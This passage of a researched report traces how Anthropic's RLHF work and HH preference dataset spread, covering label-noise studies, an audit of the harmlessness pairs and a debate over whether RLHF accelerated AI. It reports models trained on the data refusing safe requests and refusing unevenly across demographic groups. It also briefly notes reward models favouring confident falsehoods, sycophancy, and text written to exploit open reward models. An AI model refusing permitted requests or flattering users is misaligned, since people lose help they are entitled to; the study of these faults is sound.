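Voting means asking the model to judge the same answers several times and taking the majority verdict. On RewardBench, six votes raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 87.0% to 89.6%, slightly above the 88.7% of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the model's errors had been independent from one vote to the next, even five votes would have raised the score to about 98%. The much smaller gain suggests that the model usually repeats its mistakes, so voting reduces its inconsistency without correcting its biases.

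DeepSeek says the method significantly improved its model's results in subjective evaluations. However, the report doesn't list the principles or compare versions trained with and without them, so outsiders can't check how closely the company followed Anthropic's method. This is separate from the later distillation allegations against DeepSeek, because using a published method requires no access to Claude.

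Anthropic developed the method to make assistants harmless with fewer human labels, but DeepSeek presents it as a general source of rewards that helps models improve themselves. Anthropic's safety research had the side effect of making a competitor's models better at ordinary tasks.

### Three words that everyone uses

Many more companies use Anthropic's terms for the goals of alignment. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen. He concluded that all six pursue helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, the goals that Askell and colleagues set out in 2021, and called them an "undeclared authority" for the field.

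The wording is sometimes identical. Alibaba's developers wrote that post-training makes Qwen 2 "helpful, honest, and harmless", and OpenAI used the words "helpfulness and harmlessness" for GPT-4. In other cases, Chalkidis had to interpret a company's stated goals to match them to the three categories. Google's goals for Gemini, for example, included creativity, factuality and safety. Almost any company would want its product to be useful, accurate and safe, so a broad match is weak evidence that a company got the idea from Anthropic.

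Companies that describe their training in the same words may have used different methods or data. For Qwen 2.5, Alibaba gave its annotators six criteria, including conciseness and relevance. Meta collected data on "helpfulness" and "safety" and also used Anthropic's comparisons for both, but it did not adopt the full phrase "helpful, honest, and harmless".

### Why the trail fades after 2023

Chalkidis asked ten questions about each family, including who chose the goals, who labelled the data, how many comparisons there were and whether the company had published them. He graded the answers from 0, for no information, to 4, for information that met the standards of open science. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had given high-quality information about early models, and all three later gave much less or stopped. His findings on preference data show the change:

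| Family | Early documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | InstructGPT: labellers, ranking method and number of prompts | GPT-4: mentions comparisons but not how many. GPT-5: does not mention how it used human data |
| Claude | 2022 papers: full description and public dataset | Claude 2: mentions feedback in other languages but not how much. Later models: no amounts |
| Llama | Llama 2: 1.4 million comparisons and the public sets used | Llama 3: annotators also edit answers. Llama 4: a vague reference to vendors' data and synthetic data |
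| Gemini | Gemini 1: raters compare and comment on answers, no amounts | Gemini 1.5: brief mention of comparisons |
| Gemma | Raters compare pairs, no amounts | Few further details |
| Qwen | Qwen 2: annotators rank answers, no amounts | Qwen 3: general goals only |

Claude was the only one of the six families with any published preference data, and Anthropic released nothing comparable for later models. OpenAI published comparisons of summaries and of long answers to questions, but they came from earlier projects that Chalkidis considers only loosely related to GPT.

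Chalkidis thinks three explanations matter more than commercial secrecy, though he doesn't rule secrecy out. Companies' reports now concentrate on reasoning, images and tool use. The basic method of learning from human comparisons may have changed too little to be worth describing again. Companies also rely much more on AI feedback and other synthetic data, and Meta's developers wrote that most of Llama 3's training data came from models.

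If companies are only being secretive, they may still be training on Anthropic's HH dataset, but if they have switched to synthetic data, they have probably stopped, since a current model can write and judge better replies than those Anthropic collected in 2021 and 2022. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. Chalkidis could examine only what companies had chosen to publish, and he left out several developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral. He also left out Microsoft's Phi models, whose reports still named the dataset at the end of 2024.

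Llama is the hardest case to interpret because it is unclear whether Meta used Anthropic's comparisons after Llama 2. Meta had kept them in Llama 2 because they did no harm, and it had no obvious reason to delete them afterwards. For Llama 3, Meta reported using "all of our preference data" for reward modelling after removing pairs with similar responses. That phrase could include the public comparisons or only the ones Meta had paid for.

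## What outside researchers learned from the data, and the flaws that spread with it

It is hard to tell which companies used the HH dataset after 2023. Researchers' use is easier to trace because they have to name their data for their results to be credible. Some used the dataset to test new training methods, and others studied the dataset itself and found serious problems in it.

### A shared test for new training methods

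Researchers testing a new way to learn from preferences need data that others can also get, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the method or the data caused an improvement. Google's researchers used Anthropic's preference pairs to test AI feedback for this reason, and Rafailov and colleagues used them to test DPO on conversation.

The researchers started with Pythia-2.8B, a public language model with no assistant training, because Anthropic had not released the assistant that wrote the replies. They first fine-tuned the model on the chosen replies, to bring its writing closer to the text in the pairs, and then ran DPO. They tested it on conversations with one human message and one assistant reply. GPT-4 compared each new answer with the reply that Anthropic's crowdworker had chosen. A win rate of 50% would mean the model's answers were about as good as the chosen replies.

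DPO was the only computationally efficient method to get above 50%. Fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone did not, and neither did giving the original Pythia model two examples to follow. The method that came closest to DPO generated 128 answers to every question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, which is too slow for a real product.

This was weaker evidence that DPO beats PPO. On the HH data, Rafailov and colleagues tested only a PPO model that someone else had trained, and otherwise used the best of 128 answers as a rough stand-in for PPO. They checked GPT-4 against human judges only on summaries, where it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (67% against 65% in the comparison involving DPO). The chosen replies were also easier to beat than their name suggests, because many of them are bad.

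### Why training kept going wrong

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, working with ByteDance, used the data to study why RLHF so often failed. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on Anthropic's pairs of replies and another on Chinese pairs that professional annotators had labelled for them. The Chinese model was more accurate. The researchers thought this was because one reply in a Chinese pair was usually clearly better than the other, while the replies in many of Anthropic's pairs were about equally good.

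The English reward model also tended to give high scores to confident falsehoods. In one test pair, a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. The crowdworker chose a reply that asked questions about the dish over one that described it as a porridge, but the reward model scored the porridge reply higher.

Bai and colleagues had reported the same weakness in 2022. Their reward model picked the better answer on 86% of Anthropic's test questions, but the three errors it was most confident about all involved honesty. In the worst one, the model strongly preferred a polished but inaccurate account of American presidential elections to an admission of ignorance. An outside group could now use the public data to reproduce the problem.

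The Fudan group ran its reinforcement learning experiments mostly on its own Chinese data. In ordinary PPO training, the loss stabilized and the reward kept rising, so the run appeared to be going well, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the replies to be improving. The assistant had fallen into a fixed pattern of longer replies that scored highly. Zheng and colleagues therefore advised developers to monitor reply length, KL divergence from the starting model, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. When a model collapses, its replies get longer and their perplexity becomes unusually low.

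Zheng and colleagues' remedy, PPO-max, combines several known techniques, such as limiting extreme rewards and first training the part of the system that predicts future reward. The most important was the KL penalty, which they found critical and gave a weight of 0.05, while Anthropic had used only 0.001. At a KL divergence of 10, the penalty takes 0.5 off the score with their weight and 0.01 with Anthropic's. Model size may explain some of the disagreement, since the Fudan models had seven billion parameters and Anthropic's largest had 52 billion. Bai and colleagues had also found small models harder to keep stable.

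Zheng and colleagues then used PPO-max to train an English assistant. On harmful requests, human judges preferred it to the version with only supervised fine-tuning 62% of the time, preferred the fine-tuned version 5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On ordinary requests the gap was much smaller, at 44% to 30%. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) credits PPO-max with making training more stable.

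### Ten reward models vote on the labels

In the group's second paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of the trouble in the labels. (This is a different Wang from the one who led HelpSteer2.) They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's pairs, each time in a different random order. For each pair they calculated the preference strength, which is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's, averaged over the ten models. About 25% of the pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models gave the rejected reply a higher score on average, even though they had been trained on those labels.

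Three of their examples show the range. The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the strength:

| Request | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Strength | Predicted chance that a judge prefers the chosen reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | Says only that this is a tough one | Gives a paragraph of sensible advice | −5.86 | 0.3% |
| Help with a running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 50% |
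| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 99.99% |

Reward models trained on the same data can share the same mistakes, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. Among the 500 pairs with the highest strength, GPT-4 agreed with the original label 95.6% of the time. For pairs with strength near zero, it agreed 54.4% of the time, little better than chance. Among the 500 with the lowest strength, it agreed only 16.4% of the time, so its choice usually matched the reward models' rather than the crowdworker's.

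They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the weakest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did no better than guessing. When the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the weakest two tenths, the same pairs became useful for training.

Correcting or softening the doubtful labels also made reinforcement learning steadier. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the KL penalty. With a reward model trained on the original labels, the assistant's divergence from its starting point rose sharply late in training and fluctuated widely. With corrected labels, it rose steadily. Bad labels were therefore probably one reason the group had needed such a strong penalty the year before. The corrected reward models also produced assistants that, as judged by GPT-4, handled harmful requests much better and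 improved less on ordinary ones.

However, swapping labels by majority vote could make the honesty problem worse. The Fudan group's reward model had preferred the response with the invented porridge to the one with honest questions. If ten such models vote on a similar pair, they will mark the crowdworker's choice as an error, and swapping the label will teach the next model to prefer the invention. The vote may also mark a minority preference as a mistake. GPT-4's agreement is reassuring about the average pair, but doesn't rule out these errors.

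### Why accuracy stalls

Even good reward models seldom match more than about three-quarters of the labels in the HH dataset. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), who introduced RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the ceiling for such datasets at 60% to 70% and attributed this to disagreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues put the rate at which annotators agree with each other at about the same level, 60% to 70%.

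The true ceiling should be somewhat higher. Suppose that each pair has one reply that most people would prefer, and that any one judge picks it with probability p. Two judges agree if they both pick it or both pick the other one:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. At that rate of agreement, even a perfect reward model, which would always predict the majority's choice, would match only about 75% of the individual labels. At the 73% agreement that OpenAI reported, the ceiling on accuracy would be 84%.

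A ceiling of 75% fits the results fairly well. Anthropic's best reward model scored between 67% and 74% on the three tranches of helpfulness pairs, and CarperAI's and Meta's scored 72% on helpfulness pairs. But the calculation wrongly treats every pair as equally difficult. The 63% also comes from only about 320 pairs and compares two groups who may have had different standards. A reward model can learn the crowdworkers' habits as well as their judgement, and Anthropic's model agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did.

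The Fudan group's 25% is close to the same limit but isn't independent evidence for it. A negative strength means the ten models together got a training pair wrong, so the figure is just another way of saying they got about 75% right. The agreement with GPT-4 is better evidence that many of these labels are wrong.

RewardBench tried to avoid the problem by using pairs with a checkable reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug in the other answer's code. The leading reward model at the time scored 97% on reasoning and code but 74% on a group of older test sets that included 6,192 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, scored 97.5% on the easier chat questions and 52.8% on the older sets. RewardBench gave the older sets half weight in the overall score, partly because they were noisy.

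Noisy labels also mislead researchers who use the dataset as a benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained on the original labels had learned the labels' errors, and so scored higher on the original test labels than models trained on corrected labels. A researcher who looked only at standard accuracy would have picked the wrong model.

### What the "harmless" replies contain

Khaoula Chehbouni, Jonathan Colaço Carr and three colleagues at McGill University and the research institute Mila in Montreal read the harmlessness pairs one by one. They released *Beyond the Safety Bundle* in 2024 and revised it in 2025. They believe it is the first outside audit of a preference dataset.

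The auditors read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories, then labelled a random 4,200, a tenth of the harmlessness pairs. They accepted the crowdworkers' ideas of harm and asked only what kind of reply had won:

| Category | Share | What the chosen reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Fails to understand, repeats the question, asks for more information or writes nonsense |
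| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions |

One of the unhelpful replies, to a request for a list of perverse words, has a placeholder where a word should be. In one of the harmful pairs, a user claiming to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The rejected reply suggests also accusing him of an earlier killing, while the chosen reply asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick instead.

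The requests vary just as much. Anthropic had not told its workers what counted as harmful, and some asked about violent crimes while others asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup. The records have no field for severity, so a reward model gives both kinds of request the same weight. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness pairs than in the helpfulness pairs, while the reverse is true of "old", "young" and "American".

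### Models that apologize instead of answering

To see what a model would learn from the HH dataset, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on it. They chose models from before extensive safety training became common, so that any safety behaviour would come from the dataset. Each model went through one round of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies and two rounds of DPO, as in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment.

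They made three versions of each. One used only the helpfulness pairs and one used the full dataset. The third used a filtered dataset without any conversation that mentioned one of 50 words for groups of people. The test was XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how Skynet wiped out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Each model answered every request 25 times. These are the shares of answers that the auditors counted as refusals:

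| Model | Requests | Helpfulness pairs only | Full dataset | Filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Without the harmlessness pairs, the models refused almost nothing, as Bai and colleagues had warned of assistants trained only to be helpful. The pairs also reduced toxic text. When the auditors gave GPT-2 Large the beginnings of toxic sentences, the share it completed with toxic text at least once in 25 tries fell from 54% to 16%.

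The drawback was that the models also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe requests, often by claiming not to understand, as the unhelpful chosen replies do. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia apologized and asked the user to rephrase the question. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large used the word "sorry" in 20% of its answers, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness pairs alone.

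Refusals also depended on which group a question mentioned. The auditors took 25 safe XSTest questions about groups of people and substituted each of the 50 words in turn. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older". According to the auditors, the model had learned to associate some groups with harm because people had mentioned them so often while trying to provoke it.

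The filtered dataset supports this explanation. It has only about 4% fewer pairs, yet GPT-2 Large trained on it refused fewer safe questions about almost every group. Filtering made the models treat different groups more fairly, but it didn't make them much better at recognizing danger. On XSTest as a whole, it mostly made them refuse fewer requests, both safe and unsafe. The gap between GPT-2 Large's refusal rates for unsafe and safe requests was 27.5 percentage points before filtering and 26 after. Pythia's gap shrank from 28 points to 22, and only OPT's grew, by about one point.

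### How much weight the audit can bear

The shares in the three categories are the auditors' own judgement, and only one of them read each conversation. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, the two sets of labels agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.50. The totals barely moved, which suggests that the overall picture is right even if many individual labels are debatable. (The second set of totals adds up to 413 conversations instead of 400, so at least one figure must be wrong.)

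A chosen reply can also be harmful when the label is correct. The crowdworker in the detective's conversation had two terrible replies to compare and may well have identified the worse one correctly. A reward model can still learn from that pair that inventing a second murder is worse. The auditors say this themselves and call the problem an "illusion of choice". Their 43.7% concerns pairs with no good reply to choose, so it measures something different from the Fudan group's 25%, which concerns labels that may be the wrong way round.

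The refusal rates are harder to interpret. The auditors counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, such as "I'm sorry". This method can't distinguish refusals based on danger from those based on confusion, and the trained models' answers often expressed confusion. The 61.2% rate for unsafe requests therefore overstates how much GPT-2 Large had learned about safety. The rate for safe requests is more informative, because a user who wants to end a contract gets no help whether the model is overcautious or confused.

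The three models also had at most 2.8 billion parameters, too few for the experiment to show how a large assistant would behave. Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models learned helpfulness and harmlessness together much more easily, so a modern model might not confuse a group's name with a threat in the same way.

The training method may matter more than size. The auditors began by fine-tuning on the chosen replies, so their models were trained to write the same replies that the audit classified as unhelpful or harmful. Anthropic never did this, and the dataset's Hugging Face page warns against it. Without a version that skipped this stage, it is unclear how much of the over-refusal came from imitation and how much from the comparisons. The experiment is still a fair test for the many outsiders who used the data this way, following the DPO paper or fine-tuning on the replies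 directly as Stability AI did.

### Who cited the work, and for what

The auditors also used Google Scholar's ranking to survey 100 prominent papers that cite Bai and colleagues' April 2022 paper. Fewer than half were about safety, which surprised the auditors because Anthropic had released the data mainly for safety research.

Of the 95 papers in their list, 16 used the dataset and the other 79 only cited the work. Eight of the 16 used the data for safety, and eight used it to test training methods. The eight safety papers include the reports on Llama 2 and on Alibaba's first Qwen models.

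The claim about safety depends on which papers count as safety research. The auditors put 42 of the 79 citing papers under alignment, and adding the eight that used the data for safety gives 50 of 95, slightly more than half. They put a well-known paper on sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear, among the tests of training methods, although many researchers would call sycophancy a safety problem. The ranking also favours heavily cited papers, so it provides little information about the hundreds of others.

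About half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness or an alignment tax. The auditors object that these papers treat the trade-off as inevitable, when some of it comes from poor data. They have a point, since refusing a safe question because it mentions Hispanic people makes no one safer. But Bai and colleagues presented the conflict as partly real, and the auditors agree that no answer to a request for help with a murder can be both helpful and harmless.

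### Did release spread the flaws or expose them?

Anthropic had described the main flaw before it released the harmlessness pairs. Bai and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the data were "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". The audit quantified this flaw and also found uneven treatment of different groups, which the footnote had not mentioned.

The files spread more widely than the warning did. By the time of the audit, Hugging Face listed more than 200 models trained on the dataset. Each record labels one reply "chosen" and the other "rejected", but includes nothing about how the worker chose. Even Rafailov and colleagues, who used the data carefully, wrote that the replies came from an unknown language model, although Anthropic's paper describes the models in some detail.

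Some of the flaws spread to other datasets. The auditors report that in BeaverTails, which grew out of Anthropic's data, annotators marked 45% of the preferred answers as harmful. But the dataset includes this label for each answer, so a developer can remove the harmful ones.

How much harm reached the public is unknown. In a separate 2024 study, Chehbouni and other colleagues found that Llama 2's excessive caution affected some demographic groups more than others. Meta trained Llama 2's safety reward model partly on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs but probably used more of its own safety comparisons, so the study does not establish that Anthropic's data caused the problem.

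Releasing the data helped outside researchers find its flaws, but the flaws spread first. Most of the open assistants trained on the data appeared in 2023, and the two detailed studies of its labels appeared in 2024. A clear warning in the files themselves, or a field recording whether each reply was acceptable, would have prevented some of the damage with little effort. Keeping the data private would have prevented more of it, but then the Fudan and Montreal groups could not have studied the data. Wang and colleagues have since published a copy of the dataset with the preference strength of every pair, so that other developers can find the doubtful labels. OpenAI kept most of its InstructGPT comparisons private, so nobody outside the company can check whether they are any better.

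## Did publishing speed up the building of capable assistants?

UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch. OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, which safety researchers had developed. People worried about AI risk began to debate whether those researchers had sped up the race they feared. The debate was mostly about OpenAI's invention of the method, so it applies only partly to Anthropic's papers and data.

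### Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF research

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and defended that work in January 2023. His long-term interest was how people could supervise AI systems whose actions are too complicated for them to judge. One proposed solution is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Like RLHF, debate and similar methods require a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Most researchers before 2017 considered this impractical. Christiano thought somebody had to make the basic version work before anyone could study how it fails.

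He thought the harm was small because RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time. Imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and companies could fix the obvious faults in other ways. He expected RLHF to matter more later, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contribution to progress to be small too.

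Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

He also argued that holding back would only delay the change and make it more abrupt. If nobody made language models useful, people would underestimate them for longer and then rush to invest when they realized what the models could do.

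Later in the discussion, he said the objection he found most convincing was that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He had hoped to build debate and related methods on top of RLHF, but they needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. This objection implies that his work was less beneficial, but not that it did more harm.

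### Oliver Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that hosts online discussion of AI safety, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and had removed an obstacle to selling language models. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he gave RLHF most of the credit. He also doubted that others would have developed it soon, since no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training by then, apart from Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its people had worked at OpenAI.

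Christiano answered that ChatGPT's underlying model, GPT-3.5, was much better than GPT-3. He had seen direct comparisons between text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, and text-davinci-002, which it trained by imitation, and he said the difference was real but modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could easily use it in a chat window, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out by the time GPT-4 appeared.

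John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, later gave some support to both men. In May 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that someone with permission to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. The developer would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, which Schulman thought would have been difficult. A single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough.

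Christiano was therefore probably right that reinforcement learning had a substitute. But the substitute also relied on people repeatedly correcting a model's output, which is much more work than collecting good examples once.

Schulman also said that the latest version of GPT-4 had an Elo rating about 100 points above the original's, and that most of the gain came from post-training. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of them. Post-training had clearly become valuable by 2024, as Christiano had expected, though the term covers better data and more rounds of training as well as RLHF.

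### One to four weeks, or eight to sixteen?

The two men then estimated how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, would arrive because of ChatGPT:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | 2% to 5% of the 2023 total | $10 billion out of $200 billion to $500 billion |
| How much a dollar of it advances AGI | Did not adjust for this | 3 to 5 times as much as other AI investment |
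| AGI arrives earlier by | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka got to $10 billion by guessing that total investment could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but was willing to accept it once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting.

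If progress were proportional to investment, investing 2% to 5% more for one year would add one to two and a half weeks of progress. Christiano estimated that a one-year increase would add less than a week. His overall estimate was one to four weeks, though he said he hadn't thought much about it. Habryka believed the extra money would go more directly into building AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse.

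Multiplying Christiano's estimate by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which includes Habryka's range. Most of their disagreement could therefore come from that multiplier, which Habryka called a guess with "huge uncertainty".

Another commenter thought the investment total was inflated. Using rough figures for salaries and equipment, the commenter estimated that four large companies would each have needed about 55,000 people to spend $50 billion on AI in 2023. A smaller total would make a $10 billion effect harder to believe.

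These estimates are for the release of a product. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would be four to eight weeks on his figures. The effect of publishing a paper or a dataset must be smaller.

### What Bing's chatbot showed

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot, codenamed Sydney, in its Bing search engine. It became hostile to some users and repeated itself, and it grew more erratic in long conversations. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

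Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that Microsoft had fine-tuned an early version of GPT-4 on sample conversations because it had no time for RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was GPT-4. Habryka saw this as a test of the next-best alternative to RLHF. Microsoft had a stronger model than ChatGPT's, but he thought its product was not commercially viable.

Other people in the discussion blamed careless training. Text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA had not gone through RLHF either, and one commenter pointed out that they didn't repeat themselves as Bing's chatbot did. The chatbot also read live search results, including what people were writing about it, which gave users another way to manipulate it.

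The basic facts about Bing's training are disputed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training. According to the *New Yorker*, Microsoft did use RLHF, with hundreds of workers comparing answers, but this may have happened after the launch. Bing is therefore weak evidence about how well imitation works when a company does it properly.

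One commenter guessed that imitation is nearly as good as RLHF at producing good answers but much worse at preventing bad ones. The Fudan University experiments from later that year fit this guess, since RLHF had a much clearer advantage over imitation on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot has to consider the chatbot's worst answers, so RLHF could matter a lot commercially even if it improves the average answer only slightly.

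Bing is also evidence about the effect of publishing, though the discussion largely missed this. By February 2023 the InstructGPT paper had been public for 11 months, and Anthropic's April paper and helpfulness comparisons for ten. If Branwen was right, Microsoft had the published method, free data and an early version of GPT-4, but still could not set up RLHF in the two and a half months after ChatGPT appeared. It would also have needed working code, its own data and experienced staff, which are much harder to get from a paper.

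### Would others have done it anyway?

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, objected to Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that an idea can be obvious to one group and still go unused for years. Few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and they faced little commercial pressure before ChatGPT.

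Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step. For a few years, the technique was known mainly to a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon. Once it became widely known, laboratories trained their models to do it and got significantly better results.

Publicity can speed up progress, but Anthropic's case was different because the basic idea was already public by 2022. OpenAI had published work on language models trained with human preferences in 2019 and 2020.

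Conjecture also argued that small early gains have large effects because progress is exponential. This is only partly true. If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 1% brings every later level forward by log₂(1.01) years, or about five days. The difference in capability keeps growing, but any particular danger arrives five days earlier, whether it is one year away or ten. An early gain moves the date further only if it also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investment. Habryka's argument about money therefore matters more than Conjecture's argument about exponential growth.

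Conjecture's warning that small contributions add up is more convincing. Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done the most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. If 100 people each brought AGI forward by three days, the total would be about ten months. Many of those people had no safety motive and would not have stopped, but each of the others could truthfully say their own contribution was tiny.

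Conjecture wanted a much higher standard of proof for safety work that advances capabilities. Money and prestige already encourage people to find reasons to do such work, and one group can go ahead even if all the others object.

### Where Anthropic drew the line

In March 2023, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* divided the company's research into three types. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, and Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish this work, to avoid speeding up progress. "Alignment capabilities" covers methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, including RLHF and Constitutional AI. "Alignment science" is the study of how well those methods work and what happens inside models.

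Anthropic acknowledged that people debated whether RLHF was safety research, since it also makes money, and argued that it was. It said that Constitutional AI would not have been possible without RLHF, that better-behaved models could help with safety research, and that companies would have a reason to invest in alignment if it made products more valuable. In the last argument, Anthropic accepted that RLHF helps companies build better products and treated this as part of its benefit.

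Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That same spring, it published its RLHF paper and the helpfulness comparisons, explaining how to build an assistant before it released its own. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

A commenter on the post found this inconsistent, because if much of Claude's value came from RLHF, the reasons for holding back Claude might also apply to some of the research behind it. The commenter asked whether Anthropic should look more closely at individual results instead of dividing research by type. Even work meant to explain models can advance capabilities. Stanford researchers had recently credited such work with inspiring Hyena, a model design meant to handle much longer texts with less computation.

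An Anthropic researcher replied that the company didn't consider any area automatically safe to publish. It weighed the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and had a formal review for difficult cases. The researcher thought it would be irresponsible to discuss the criteria in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's 2022 releases would have met them.

Publishing the method while holding back the product is defensible. The InstructGPT paper was public for more than eight months before ChatGPT without starting a race between Google and Microsoft. ChatGPT started that race because investors and executives could try it themselves. If Habryka was right about the importance of that race, keeping Claude private in 2022 may have done more to avoid acceleration than keeping the RLHF paper private would have.

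### The case for opening reward models too

*On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, an essay written soon after ChatGPT's launch, calls on companies to publish their reward models and the data behind them. Anthropic had released the data but not the reward models.

The essay mainly argues that open reward models would make alignment cheaper. Developers would save the cost of collecting feedback and could release an aligned model sooner. Outsiders could look for faults while the stakes were still low, and see whose values the model rewarded. Poets or mathematicians could contribute judgements that ordinary crowdworkers cannot make. Companies could still compete on the size of their models, their other data and their business partnerships.

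The author considered reward models much safer to release than large language models, because most of an assistant's abilities come from pretraining. But the essay also describes alignment as a "performance subsidy", citing instruction-tuned models that people preferred to models 100 times larger. If reward models improve products that much, releasing them helps competitors build better products, even if it adds little to the underlying models' abilities.

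A commenter also warned that people could study an open reward model and learn to write text that it overrates, much as website owners try to manipulate search rankings. The author suggested publishing one reward model for training and keeping another secret for testing.

Calls for openness have continued. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers should release their datasets, model checkpoints and tests from the start, because secrecy is itself dangerous in safety-critical work. But Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn that better alignment methods also help governments and others who want to use AI for censorship, a separate risk from faster progress.

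### Can anyone measure the capability gains?

Christiano and Habryka had to rely on guesses. In the most relevant attempt at measurement since then, *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether tests of safety measure something different from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated the score with principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of test results that varies most between models, and it explained about 71% of the variation in those results.

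They then compared how the models ranked on this score and on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative one that more capable models tended to do worse on safety:

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as judged by a language model | 79% |
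| Chatbot Arena | Winning votes from human users | 62% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to get around safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability tests was about 68%, so tests of whether people like a model's answers were almost as closely related to capability as capability tests are to each other. Around half of the safety tests had this problem. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could use such tests for "safetywashing", or presenting ordinary improvements as progress on safety.

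These results do not show how much safety research advances capabilities. Larger models usually give answers that people prefer, which would produce the correlation even if research on preferences added nothing to capability. Measuring the effect of preference training requires comparing the same model before and after it. Anthropic did this in 2022 and found small gains in its larger models, mostly in abilities they already had.

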